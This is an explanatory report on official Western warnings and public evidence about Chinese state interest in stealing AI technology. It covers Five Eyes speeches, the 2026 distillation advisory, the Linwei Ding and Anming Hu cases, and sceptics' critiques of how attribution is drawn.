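# Official warnings and disclosed evidence of Chinese state interest in Western AI

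## What counts as evidence that a state wants another country's AI

Since at least 2022, the heads of Western security services have publicly warned that the Chinese state is trying to obtain Western artificial intelligence (AI). Companies that develop AI models have also reported attacks on their staff, misuse of their models and mass copying of the models' output. The Chinese government denies the charges. Most of the intelligence behind the warnings is secret, but a good deal of other material is public, so outsiders can examine what it shows about the Chinese state's intent toward Western AI.

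In July 2022 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, told business and university leaders that public plans such as Made in China 2025, an industrial strategy, "show the intent plainly" (MI5, 2022). Such a plan shows that a government wants to lead in a technology, but showing that it intends to do so by taking other people's work requires separate evidence.

### Interest, attempt, acquisition, direction

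Discussions of AI espionage tend to conflate four claims. State interest is a government's wish to obtain or use a technology, whether or not it acts on that wish or breaks any law. An attempt is an effort by anyone to obtain the technology without permission. Acquisition means the attempt succeeded. State direction means a government body ordered, paid for or knowingly steered the attempt, rather than merely benefiting from it.

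To see how they differ, suppose an engineer at an American AI company copies design files to a private account, resigns, and two months later runs the technical side of a start-up in Shenzhen.

A government plan that lists AI hardware among its priorities would show state interest, regardless of anything the engineer did. Showing interest takes little evidence. Mike Burgess, then Australia's security chief, said at a 2023 summit that the Hoover Institution (2023) hosted at Stanford that "all nations spy". He called China's openness about what it wants to develop "fine and entirely appropriate" but objected to its methods.

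Evidence of the attempt would come from the American company's logs, which would show what files the engineer opened, when, and where the copies went. Lies to the employer would strengthen the case, because people sometimes keep old work for innocent reasons. But the logs would show only the engineer's attempt, not whether anyone in Beijing was involved.

Proving acquisition requires evidence from the recipient. An upload to a private account proves only that the engineer held a copy. Investigators would want to find the files on the start-up's machines, or a product that reproduces the original design, including its mistakes. Even that would show only that a company had the technology, and investigators would still have to trace the files from the company to a ministry or a military laboratory.

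Direction by the state is the hardest to show. Messages in which an intelligence officer asks for those particular files would show it, as would a payment for them. A city government's grant to the start-up would not, since cities give grants to many start-ups. The grant would be stronger evidence if the officials knew what the engineer had brought along, and stronger still if they had asked for it beforehand. A criminal conviction might not prove direction either, because the American crime of economic espionage depends on whether the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign state, and a thief can intend that without any request from its government.

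The four are not cumulative. For example, an intelligence officer whose hacking fails has made a directed attempt but acquired nothing. A company that copies a rival's work for profit has acquired something, perhaps with no official involved.

Reports often blur the last distinction by writing "China" for "Chinese companies". In September 2026 three American agencies published an advisory about the mass copying of model outputs, with "China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies" as the subject of its title. Kelley (2026) covered it under the headline *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*. The agencies wrote that the copying went on "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) notes that being aware of the copying is not the same as directing it.

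### What there is to take

An AI developer owns several kinds of thing worth having.

- Model weights are the trained numbers that make up a model, and whoever holds a copy can run the model without the developer's help.
- Training methods are the recipes: which data to use, in what order and with what settings.
- Chip and data-centre designs cover the processors that train models and the systems that make thousands of them work as one machine.
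- Model outputs are the text and code that a model returns to its users, and a rival can train another model on them, a technique called distillation, which copies some of the first model's abilities without touching its weights.
- Skilled people carry know-how that nobody has written down.

Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, call an AI model's weights the developer's "crown jewels" because all the money spent on data, algorithms and computing power goes into producing them.

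The same suspicion implies different conduct depending on whether it concerns model weights, outputs or hiring. If an outsider had a copy of secret weights, that would suggest a break-in or a disloyal insider, because customers never receive them. Some developers publish their weights, and downloading those is not theft. Anyone with an account can get outputs, so accusations about them usually concern false identities, broken terms of service or the sheer volume collected. Hiring is usually lawful. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said at the Hoover Institution that there was "nothing inherently wrong with talent plans", the Chinese government schemes that offer money and posts to people who bring skills to China. He objected to the abuse of these plans for theft. Burgess argued that the harm grows when a country combines recruited expertise with stolen intellectual property.

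### The accusers and the accused

Five domestic security services have led the public warnings: the FBI in the United States, MI5 in Britain, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation and the New Zealand Security Intelligence Service. Their countries make up the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance. These services catch spies at home and advise likely targets. Cyber agencies work alongside them. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications for the United States and helps defend the country's networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advises American companies and public bodies, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) does similar work.

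The accusations centre on three Chinese bodies: the Ministry of State Security (MSS), which is China's main civilian intelligence service; the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police; and the People's Liberation Army, which has its own intelligence arm. The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026), drawing on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, names these three as the main managers of Chinese espionage and cites an unnamed European agency's estimate that they deploy about 600,000 people. That figure includes both intelligence and security staff, with no indication of how many work on technology, let alone AI.

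A break-in by a private contractor does not always show state direction, because the contractor may have acted on orders or may have broken in first and looked for a buyer afterwards. In August 2025 the NCSC (2025) and agencies from twelve other countries named three Chinese technology companies, Sichuan Juxinhe, Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie, as enablers of a cyber campaign.

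In 2022, McCallum said he was speaking of the Chinese Communist Party and "certain parts of the Chinese State", not the Chinese people. This qualification is useful because a municipal office that recruits engineers and an MSS bureau that runs agents both belong to the state, but proof that one is interested in another country's AI does not establish that the other is.

Some people fit none of these categories. In November 2026, officials at the White House, the FBI and the CIA were debating whether a woman close to Jensen Huang, of the chip designer Nvidia, was a Chinese spy, according to AsiaOne's *US officials divided over Chinese spying allegations following Jensen Huang's return* (2026). The officials had access to classified files, but The Korea Daily, citing CNN, reported that some thought she was a formal intelligence operative and others thought she was an ordinary citizen whom the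 state had co-opted. The allegation remains unproven, and CBS News' *Nvidia investigates CEO Jensen Huang* reported that Nvidia's board saw no reason to believe that anyone had compromised company secrets.

### Attribution and the language of confidence

Attribution is the judgement of who carried out a cyber operation. Investigators look at the servers the attackers used, code also found in earlier attacks, the language of stray comments in the code and the hours the attackers worked. These traces may lead to a group, and sometimes to a city, but they are much weaker evidence of who the group works for. Two labels therefore need to be distinguished. "China-linked" means that somebody judges a group to operate from China or in Chinese, while "state-sponsored" means that the reporting body judges the group to be working for a government.

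Researchers have written about the wide gap between the two labels. In *Honing Cyber Attribution*, Canfil (2016) studied how states delegate hacking to outsiders and argued that standard technical methods produce false positives. He concluded that a state has probably backed an attack only under much narrower conditions than people commonly suppose.

When intelligence analysts reach a judgement, they express their uncertainty on two scales. Likelihood is how probable it is that the statement is true, and confidence is how good the basis for that estimate is. Britain and the United States have each published definitions of their terms for likelihood, in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) and in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies.

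| British term (UK government) | Approximate probability | American term (ODNI) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | up to 5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
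| Almost certain | 95% or more | Almost certain | 95–99% |

"Likely" is therefore a weaker word than it may sound, since on either scale it leaves at least a one-in-five chance, and perhaps close to an even chance, that the statement is false. A conclusion that depends on two uncertain claims is less certain than either one. Suppose an analyst thinks it highly likely that the invented engineer handed over the files and, if that happened, likely that an intelligence officer had asked for them. On the British figures, the chance that both are true runs from 0.80 × 0.55 to 0.90 × 0.75, or from 44 to about 68 per cent. The whole story could be less probable than not, even though the analyst rated each part as likely or highly likely.

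Analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. British analysts base the rating on their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. "Likely, with low confidence" might mean that the estimate relies on one informant whose access nobody could check, and that a second informant could overturn it. American analysts must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

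Readers seem to mix them up anyway, and so do some of the writers. Using information up to April 2019, researchers at the National Intelligence University (2024), which trains American intelligence staff, found that the agencies had never settled what the confidence grades mean. The agencies gave most weight to the quality of sources, but some also considered the number of assumptions or the risk of deception. Many assessments appeared to default to "moderate". Two agencies may therefore mean different things by "high confidence".

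Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a German think tank, studied cases in which governments officially named the culprit behind a cyber operation and found that they stated a level of confidence or likelihood in only a few. The omission may mean that a government is certain, or it may mean nothing. In SC Magazine's account of a conference at Vanderbilt University, Rob Joyce, the NSA's cybersecurity director at the time, said that complete confidence is difficult to reach, but the same account includes the claim that an accusation from the White House podium means "100 percent".

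The table may not apply to the advisory of September 2026. The American directive governs the analytic products of intelligence agencies, and a technical warning to companies, written jointly with CISA, may not count as one. If the advisory did follow the scale, "likely" meant a 55 to 80 per cent chance of government awareness of the copying.

### Stealing AI and spying with AI

Reports regularly conflate two accusations because their wording is so similar. The first is that China steals AI. The second is that China uses AI to spy, in which case the target may be anything from personnel files to jet engine designs.

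Wray made both points at the Hoover Institution in 2023. He began with AI as an "amplifier" of misconduct, which could help criminals and states find software flaws, write code to exploit them and write better deceptive messages. Most of this was about what AI lets anyone do. He then turned to "the theft of AI" and said that the Chinese were "keenly interested in stealing our AI". He connected the two points by saying that China had already stolen vast amounts of personal and corporate data, and that AI could help it exploit that data and hack more effectively.

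The distinction wore away in the retelling. giga.law's *Five Countries Accuse China of IP Theft, Using AI for Hacking, Spying* (2023) put theft of intellectual property and AI-aided spying side by side in one sentence, as a single joint accusation. An AI-generated entry in an incident database, the OECD's *Five Eyes Alliance Accuses China of AI-Enabled Cyber Espionage and IP Theft*, went further and turned the tool into the cause, with China using AI to carry out attacks that resulted in the theft. It also classed the harm as something that had already happened, where Wray had spoken largely of what he feared. (The OECD attaches a notice that such entries do not represent its official views.)

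Using Western AI is very different from stealing it. A hacker who asks an American chatbot to polish a deceptive email has used Western AI but has not shown any wish to own it. Someone who copies a chip design by hand has stolen AI technology without using AI.

Sometimes both accusations apply to one case. In September 2026 MI5 said that Chinese intelligence had used the China General Technology Research Institute to secretly fund projects, some of them on AI, involving more than 100 academics with British links. According to ABC News' *UK tells academics to cut ties with Chinese institute* (2026), MI5 believes that the institute has very strong ties to the MSS and seeks research that would improve the state's "technical capacity for espionage". This is an allegation that the state directed AI research, though by funding it and not through theft. *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’* (Stan,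 2026) takes its title from China's rejection of the alert.

### The kinds of public evidence

The public record includes Beijing's denials and China's published plans and talent programmes, but its best-known part is the speeches and alerts of intelligence and security services. American prosecutors have brought cases against engineers accused of taking AI secrets, and court records let outsiders check details that speeches leave out. AI developers have described spear phishing of their staff (deceptive messages tailored to individuals), misuse of their models by China-linked users, and the copying of outputs across millions of exchanges. Governments also cite intelligence they do not release, which outsiders can judge only by the record of the people who vouch for it.

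## The security services' case

The officials who issue the warnings make three claims about China: it has announced that it means to lead the world in AI, it has taken other industries' secrets for decades, and it has more hackers and informants than any rival. From these they conclude that AI must be a target too. No service chief has set out the argument in quite this order, but its parts recur in speeches, alerts and testimony from 2022 to late 2026. Some parts have far more published evidence behind them than others.

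### London, July 2022

On 6 July 2022 McCallum and Wray spoke at MI5's London headquarters, the first time the heads of the two services had shared a public platform. In MI5's published text, McCallum said that "the most game-changing challenge we face" came from the Chinese Communist Party. He contrasted it with terrorism, where a lone, volatile person may act at short notice. He described the Chinese effort as planned and professional, and as "a strategic contest across decades".

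He also said MI5 was addressing executives because most of what China wanted belonged to companies and universities, and the service could not guard them all. Expanding the agencies enough to do so would be unaffordable and "wildly disproportionate" in a democracy, so he wanted the owners of the technology to protect it themselves.

McCallum then went through six ways in which his officers saw the Party extracting an advantage from Britain, most of them with examples.

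- Covert theft: late in 2021 an American court convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets from the aviation industry. Xu had also been active in Europe, in an MSS network that went after aerospace companies.
- Technology transfer: in 2017 Smith's Harlow, a British precision engineering firm, agreed to pass technology to a Chinese company, Futures Aerospace, in three stages. Futures paid £3 million for the first, received more know-how and then abandoned the deal. Smith's Harlow went into administration in 2020.
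- Research links: Britain had tightened its vetting of foreign researchers, and more than 50 students with ties to the People's Liberation Army had left.
- Informants outside government: in Germany a retired political scientist and his wife, who ran a think tank, passed information to Chinese intelligence for almost ten years.
- Approaches on networking sites: a British aviation expert went through what looked like a recruitment process and travelled twice to China, where his hosts paid him for technical details of military aircraft. Chinese intelligence officers ran the supposed company.
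- Hacking: three groups that the British government attributes to the MSS had attacked a wide range of government and commercial targets.

Xu was an officer of the state, so his case shows a state-directed attempt, and the sham employer would show another. Smith's Harlow, by contrast, sold its know-how under a contract, and McCallum did not allege that any Chinese official was involved in the deal.

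Four of the six methods came with an example from aviation or aerospace, and none of the examples involved AI. McCallum's 2022 warning was about technology in general, and he mentioned AI twice. He told people working on "cutting-edge tech, AI, advanced research or product development" that their know-how was probably of interest to the Party. Later he listed data and AI among the fields where sensitive cases were arising under Britain's new investment-screening law, but he didn't say which countries the investors came from.

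The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. and U.K. leaders raise fresh alarms about Chinese espionage* (2022) reports that Wray told the same audience Beijing was determined to steal their technology for competitive gain. He also denounced Chinese hacking and the harassment of dissidents abroad. The South China Morning Post's *Directors of FBI and Britain’s MI5 raise fresh alarms about Chinese spying* reports that he urged the executives to "take the long view" in gauging the threat. Hong Kong Free Press (2022) reported that both men described the danger from Chinese spies as paramount and growing.

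Wray blamed both Chinese companies and the Chinese state for theft. In *FBI Director Christopher Wray's Opening Remarks*, given at an earlier conference on the Justice Department's China Initiative, a programme of prosecutions, he accused Chinese companies of stealing to avoid "the hard slog of innovation". He also said that Chinese intelligence services increasingly hired hacking contractors to hide the government's part in thefts. Only the second accusation is a claim that the state directed thefts. McCallum linked companies to the state through Chinese law, which he said forces businesses and individuals to cooperate with the Party. If so, the state could demand whatever a company had stolen for its own reasons, though having that power does not show that the state has used it.

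### Stanford, October 2023

In the months before the five domestic security chiefs met at Stanford, the FBI had begun to single out AI. Wray said he was "deeply concerned" that China, if unchecked, could use advances in AI for more hacking, intellectual property theft and repression of dissidents, SecurityWeek reported. A senior FBI official told reporters that China was trying by many routes to acquire US technology to "re-create and develop and advance their AI programs", according to the American broadcaster VOA. That is closer to an allegation about AI than anything McCallum had said in London, but it leaves open whether the technology was AI itself or, for example, the chips and data that an AI programme needs.

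Anne Neuberger, a senior White House cybersecurity official, said the government had also given leading AI firms defensive briefings about their models, according to CyberScoop's *FBI warns of broad AI threats facing tech companies and the public*. She said the briefings were particularly important as firms moved from publishing their models to trying to keep them closed. Officials evidently thought the danger serious enough to act on, though such briefings help against criminals and other governments as much as against China.

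On 17 October 2023 the heads of the five services appeared together in public for the first time. Condoleezza Rice, the former US secretary of state who directs the Hoover Institution, framed most of her questions around China but noted that Russia and Iran were also after Western innovations. In the Hoover Institution's transcript, the five men differ in whom they blame and what they say about AI.

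| Speaker | Whom he blamed | What he said about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Christopher Wray, FBI | China, as the greatest threat to innovation | China wants to steal it; criminals and hackers can misuse it |
| Mike Burgess, Australia | China | His own service will use it |
| David Vigneault, Canada | China, and to a lesser extent Russia | Nothing |
| Andrew Hampton, New Zealand | China, as one of several countries in his agency's annual assessment | Nothing |
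| Ken McCallum, Britain | Adversaries in general, with one mention of the People's Liberation Army | Adversaries may gain dangerous knowledge from it; MI5 uses it to search recordings |

Only Wray accused China of wanting to steal AI. He inferred this from America's lead in the field, and described no actual or attempted theft of AI. He listed AI first among the technologies that adversaries most wanted, followed by quantum computing, biotechnology, robotics and autonomous machines.

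Wray said China had a larger hacking programme than all other major nations combined, and used it alongside spies, recruited insiders and joint ventures that looked innocent. He worried especially about young companies that had grown beyond "four guys in a garage" and developed technology of interest to China, but had not improved their security.

In the broadest accusation of the day, Burgess said the Chinese government was engaged in theft of intellectual property and acquisition of expertise that were unprecedented in human history. He distinguished acquisition from theft because, as he explained later, much of the expertise came through open academic exchange, joint ventures and company purchases. Some of the conduct he complained about is therefore lawful when taken by itself. He added that Australia had no wish to contain China and had benefited from its rise.

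Vigneault gave a military reason for concern. He said that Xi Jinping personally chairs the commission that merges civilian and military technology, and that the stated goal is to put China's armed forces ahead of America's. What Chinese researchers learn at Western universities therefore reaches a system built to find military uses for it, which would explain why a state might care about a laboratory that does no defence work. Vigneault also said that Chinese law could force "any person of Chinese origin anywhere in the world" to help China's intelligence services, a far wider claim than McCallum's in London. Taken literally, it would put a Canadian citizen with Chinese grandparents under suspicion. Vigneault warned later in the session against stigmatising anyone, and Wray said that Chinese Americans were often the Party's victims.

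(A long answer about a difficult talk with "a business leader in Canada" stands under Wray's name in the transcript. Computer Weekly's *Five Eyes chiefs warn of Chinese spying campaign to steal high-tech secrets* gives the story to Vigneault, which fits its content.)

Hampton and McCallum were the most reserved. Hampton named China once, when describing a threat assessment his agency had published a few weeks earlier. McCallum saw no need for "moral outrage" at states seeking an advantage. He referred to a Chinese body only once, when he said that a university would probably not want the People's Liberation Army to sponsor its doctoral student in advanced robotics. He had devoted a whole speech to the Chinese Communist Party fifteen months earlier, so his reserve at Stanford is very unlikely to mean that he had changed his mind about who was responsible.

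### What the five services issued together

The document that all five services released at Stanford was a set of security principles for companies. NPSA's *Five Eyes launches the Five Principles of Secure Innovation*, from the arm of MI5 that advises businesses, lists them:

1. Know the threats, including how "state-backed and hostile actors" might try to obtain the company's technology.
2. Secure the company's environment, by making somebody responsible for finding and reducing security risks.
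3. Secure its products, by building in protection from the start and managing intellectual property.
4. Secure its partnerships with investors, suppliers and collaborators.
5. Secure its growth, since new markets and new staff bring new risks.

A start-up could follow all five without forming any view about China. McCallum's statement for the launch named AI as one of three technologies whose leaders would "have the power to shape all our futures". But he attributed the "sharp rise in aggressive attempts" to steal an advantage only to "other states". The Record's *Five Eyes intelligence chiefs warn of ‘sharp rise’ in commercial espionage* (2023) pointed out that he had not identified them. New Zealand's service was similarly general, referring to "state actors" in its release, NZSIS's *Five Eyes summit promotes secure innovation* (2023).

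Press coverage gave many readers a different impression. *Five Eyes security alliance warn of ‘unprecedented’ Chinese spying* (Moon, 2023) described the event as a rare joint warning about Chinese espionage. Computer Weekly reported that the heads of the five services had warned of China's "wholesale intellectual property theft" of key technologies, including AI. In the transcript, Burgess uses the phrase about wholesale theft without listing any technologies, and Wray gives the list that begins with AI. Attributing both remarks to all five heads turned them into a joint accusation that China was stealing AI, which none of them had made in that form.

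Still, the reporters had read the occasion correctly. Wray said on stage that the five had come together because of the Chinese government, and nobody contradicted him. Off the panel he was blunter, telling an audience that the Party had made economic espionage "a central component to its national strategy", according to ABC7 News, a local broadcaster. The summit is good evidence that five services regarded China as the main threat to their countries' technology, but on AI in particular it is evidence only of what the FBI director believed.

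### More specific warnings, 2024 to 2026

A year later the five services extended the company guidance to all their countries, and this time McCallum named a country. He said in the launch statement, carried by Britain's NCSC, that "sophisticated nation-state adversaries, like China" were working hard to steal intellectual property. The partner governments used general terms. The Government of Canada's *Five Eyes intelligence partners launch shared security advice initiative for tech companies* (2024) refers to state actors who "target and steal technology and research". In ODNI's *Five Eyes Launch Shared Security Advice Campaign for Tech Startups*, America's counterintelligence chief, Mike Casey, spoke of "unprecedented threats" to emerging technology.

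In October 2025 McCallum faced questions about the collapse of a British spying case, which a prosecutor blamed on the government's refusal to call China a threat. He told reporters that Chinese state actors threatened national security "every day" and that MI5 had intervened against a threat from Beijing within the past week, according to PBS. He said these actors' activities included stealing technology secrets, but he described no theft of AI.

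Security agencies mentioned AI more often during 2026, though not always as a target for theft. In May Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, spoke of a "narrowing window" for Britain and its allies to stay ahead. Fortune (2026) linked her warning about Russian and Chinese espionage partly to how AI is changing war. In June security agencies from all five countries jointly warned that Chinese spies were aggressively using online job platforms to recruit people with access to sensitive information. This came much closer to a joint accusation than the Stanford principles had, because it named China and described the conduct. The warning could apply to engineers at AI companies, but also to civil servants and soldiers. China's embassy in London called it "entirely fabricated", according to AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026).

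The clearest statements about AI laboratories came from people who had left government or never served in it. On 25 June, David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, testified before the House Select Committee on China. Witnesses said that decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, while others cautioned against broad measures aimed at China (Magnier, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, 2026). Lawmakers described a growing campaign to obtain American AI through espionage, hacking and commercial investment (IANS, *US warns China stealing AI secrets*, 2026). A month later, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026).

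Former officials can speak more freely than serving ones, and they know how the agencies work. But they may not see current intelligence, and no service has to defend what they say. Their testimony is best treated as informed opinion about what China is likely to do.

Serving officials became more specific in September 2026. The American advisory on mass copying of model outputs named six Chinese firms. On 30 September MI5 issued its alert about the China General Technology Research Institute, the first alert it had published independently. The institute funded projects in AI, cybersecurity, covert communications and steganography (hiding messages inside ordinary files or objects).

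Unlike the speeches, the alert names an organisation, a purpose and an intelligence service that benefits. It also has legal consequences because, as Stan explained, Britain's National Security Act 2023 makes it an offence to do something likely to give material help to a foreign intelligence service if the person knows, or reasonably ought to know, that it is likely to do so. MI5 accepted that many academics had worked with the institute in good faith, and that some may not have known who was funding their project. Anyone who continues after the alert will find it much harder to plead ignorance. The alert has little direct bearing on the AI companies because it concerns paid research, not theft.

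Two weeks later, in his annual speech, McCallum described AI mainly as something that makes other threats worse. He said it was "already supercharging" some of them, above all in cybersecurity, and announced a new centre to assess such dangers. CNN's report of the speech, carried by Egypt Independent as *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026), quotes him calling Russia "aggressor number one". On China, he pointed to the recent alert and to Britain's first convictions for national security offences connected to Beijing. The more specific accusations of 2026 came in written alerts and advisories rather than in the British speeches.

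### Developers who agree

AI and cybersecurity industry leaders who testified to the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) also raised concerns that China was actively working to acquire and replicate American AI capabilities. Including replication makes the charge broader, since a company can replicate a product by studying it from outside.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, was more definite at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. He said that China was known for large-scale industrial espionage and that AI companies were almost certainly targets. He added that some secrets worth $100 million are only a few lines of code, and that he was sure people were trying to steal them.

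Amodei's point about size gives the services' argument a reason specific to AI. Someone who steals the design of a jet engine still needs a factory, special alloys and years of testing. An engineer could memorise a short training trick, and a competitor with enough chips could use it within weeks. No alarm would go off, because no large file would have been moved. The theft of a short trick is also hard to prove, since another laboratory may discover it independently. Amodei was in a position to know what his own company had seen, but on that occasion he stated a strong belief and did not describe an incident.

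### Which premises have published support

China's ambition is the easiest premise to check. VOA cites a national plan to become the world's top AI power by 2030, and Rice reminded the Stanford audience that Xi had spoken of surpassing the United States in AI. McCallum quoted Xi as saying that China must find "asymmetrical steps to catch up and overtake" the West in core technologies. These public statements establish state interest. McCallum interpreted Xi's remark as "standing on your shoulders to get ahead of you", but an asymmetrical step could equally mean investing in a technology that others have neglected.

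Solid public evidence also supports the record in other industries. Xu was convicted in court, where the defence could challenge the evidence. Moon cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, which counted 224 reported incidents of Chinese espionage in the United States since 2000, 69 per cent of them reported after Xi took office. That is about 155 incidents in roughly a decade, compared with about 70 in the twelve or so years before. Some of the rise may reflect closer attention from investigators and the press. Even so, the total is hard to reconcile with the view that the services invented the problem.

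In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets for commercial advantage, according to The Record. The agreement matters to the services' case because it separates ordinary spying, which McCallum and Burgess both said they expect, from conduct that Beijing had publicly renounced. Beijing denies breaking the agreement and has credited its progress to "the wisdom and hard work of the Chinese people".

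The services have published less evidence for China's capacity than for any other premise in their case. Wray gave no figures to support his claim about the size of China's hacking programme, and outsiders could not easily have verified any, because no major power publishes the size of its own. The claim may well be true, but listeners have to rely on the word of an official who has seen the secret estimates.

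One link from these premises to AI is Wray's remark at Stanford that stolen information often matched the sectors Beijing had publicly called priorities. He found the correlation "eerie", according to Computer Weekly. AI is one of those sectors, so it should attract theft if thefts follow Beijing's priorities. But the match is weaker evidence of state direction than it sounds, because governments tend to prioritize the most valuable technologies, and thieves without official backing would target those too.

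The inference is reasonable even without the correlation. A state that has sent intelligence officers after aviation secrets, has called AI a priority and is behind a rival in it would need a special reason not to seek AI secrets too. AI secrets are also easier to carry away than aviation secrets. This is enough to justify a security service in warning a laboratory, because precautions are a small burden compared with the loss of a model, and a warning delayed until there was proof would come too late. Concluding that the Chinese state has ordered the theft of AI secrets, or already holds them, requires evidence from AI cases, and the speeches of 2022 and 2023 contained none.

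## The sceptics' case

Few sceptics of the services' conclusion deny that China spies. The Committee of 100 (2021), an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, told Congress that there was "a legitimate concern about the threat of Chinese espionage", but attacked the Justice Department's handling of it. The sceptics dispute that the known cases show the Chinese state's involvement. They argue that most thieves acted for their own gain, that officials use "China" for too many different things, that prosecutors have often failed to prove what they announced, and that China can build good AI without stealing it. Most of the cases they rely on come from fields other than AI.

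### Private gain

An engineer who takes a design to a rival usually wants money or a better job, and many of the rivals who would pay are in China. An outsider looking at such a theft will see a Chinese company, Chinese investors and perhaps a grant from a city government, but would see much the same if an intelligence officer had commissioned it. The Chinese destination therefore does little to show whether an officer was involved, and private gain is the simpler explanation because it doesn't assume one.

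Lists of Chinese espionage include thefts that benefited companies as well as hacks of government laboratories. The *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022), from CSIS, the think tank that later counted 224 incidents, lists Qinggui Zeng, who stole paint-industry secrets for the benefit of a Chinese firm. It also lists hackers who took information from the Oak Ridge and Los Alamos national laboratories. Both kinds of entry fit the "Chinese linked" label, but the number of entries doesn't show how often the state was involved.

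The Justice Department's best-known statistic has a similar weakness. MIT Technology Review reported the department's public claim that 80 per cent of its prosecutions concerned conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. The department's web page applied the figure to economic espionage prosecutions. These always allege that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign state, so the figure excludes purely private thefts.

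Sceptics gained an example from AI itself in August 2026. A judge found too little evidence that the former Google engineer Linwei Ding meant to benefit China's government, but let Ding's theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

A thief's greed doesn't explain the buyer's motives, though. Intelligence officers look for people who need money, so a thief who wants to get rich may still be acting under state direction. Older cases may also be a poor guide to recent ones. According to Moon, CSIS believes that Chinese spying once had largely commercial aims and now serves Beijing's strategic ones. Private gain is a sensible first assumption when nothing is known about who asked for a theft, but evidence about the buyer can overturn that assumption.

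### Which China?

Margaret Lewis, a law professor at Seton Hall University, objected to how American prosecutors used the country's name. *Criminalizing China* (Lewis, 2020) is about the China Initiative, under which the Justice Department grouped its China-related cases from 2018. Lewis wrote that a defendant's connection to "China" could be nationality, national origin, ethnicity or some other tie. In the summary of a talk she gave at the University of Hong Kong (2021), she called "China" the glue holding the cases together. She argued that this created an "overinclusive conception of the threat", which tainted people and companies with no link to the party-state.

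She was mainly concerned with criminal justice, but her objection applies equally to using the cases as evidence. If a tally includes a case because the defendant has a post at a Chinese university, it cannot be evidence of what the Chinese government is doing.

In February 2020 Wray spoke of about a thousand investigations "involving China's attempted theft of U.S.-based technology", and by June he was speaking of more than 2,000 that "link back to the Chinese government". Lewis quotes both figures and notes the marked increase, but the descriptions differ. The later one could cover investigations that have nothing to do with technology, and "link back to" could mean an order from an intelligence officer or something much looser.

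A count of open investigations also measures suspicion rather than established wrongdoing. Yu (2024), in *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese*, reports that 148 individuals were charged under the China Initiative. Inquiries that did not lead to charges may still have had grounds, since some suspects are abroad and some evidence is too secret to use in court.

Defenders of the broad usage say that the parts work together. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, describes an "elaborate espionage ecosystem" run by Beijing that includes hacking, theft by insiders and technology transfer disguised as collaboration. If that is right, separating companies from ministries misses how the system operates. But the coordination is in dispute, and showing it takes evidence about the cases, not just a shared name for them. Lewis recommended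 dropping the label and looking at each case's individual characteristics, which is also sound advice for weighing the evidence.

### The China Initiative in court

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative on 1 November 2018, and Yu describes it as the Justice Department's first programme against economic espionage to single out one country. Its cases soon moved away from economic espionage. MIT Technology Review found that from 2019 the programme had largely targeted academic researchers, typically for not declaring money or posts in China. Thomas (2021), in *Judge Acquits Nanotechnologist as Pressure Mounts on DOJ China Initiative*, explains that the department believed such concealment reflected a systematic Chinese effort to exploit American research, even where nobody had stolen anything.

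In December 2021 the magazine's reporters published a database of 77 cases. Nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter of the people and institutions charged had been convicted. Most of the remaining cases were still open, and many of the defendants were abroad, where no American court could try them. The low conviction rate is therefore weaker evidence for the sceptics than it first appears, and the cases that reached a decision are more informative.

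Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, was the first academic to stand trial. FBI agent Kujtim Sadiku began investigating him after receiving information that he belonged to China's Thousand Talents programme. Hu denied this in an interview in April 2018, and Sadiku believed him but kept investigating. Hu had also mentioned his NASA grants, and Sadiku "had to do research on NASA grants" because he was unfamiliar with them. These details come from the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2021) of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee, in which Judge Thomas Varlan noted that the original suspicions of economic espionage were "ultimately deemed unfounded".

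In February 2020, prosecutors charged Hu with three counts of wire fraud and three of causing false statements. American law bars NASA from paying for joint work with China or Chinese-owned companies. Prosecutors said that Hu had concealed a part-time post at the Beijing University of Technology and so tricked NASA into funding work it was not allowed to fund.

The government had real evidence of Hu's post at the Beijing university. One contract offered him about $4,700 a month for at least two months' work a year, and he had repeatedly denied having outside employment on the University of Tennessee's annual forms. But when Hu sent his first NASA proposal to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in January 2016, he attached a letter from a collaborator at the Beijing university. Thomas reports that staff at the laboratory and in Tennessee removed the references to Chinese institutions. Hu would hardly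 have sent the letter if he had been trying to hide his Chinese connections from NASA.

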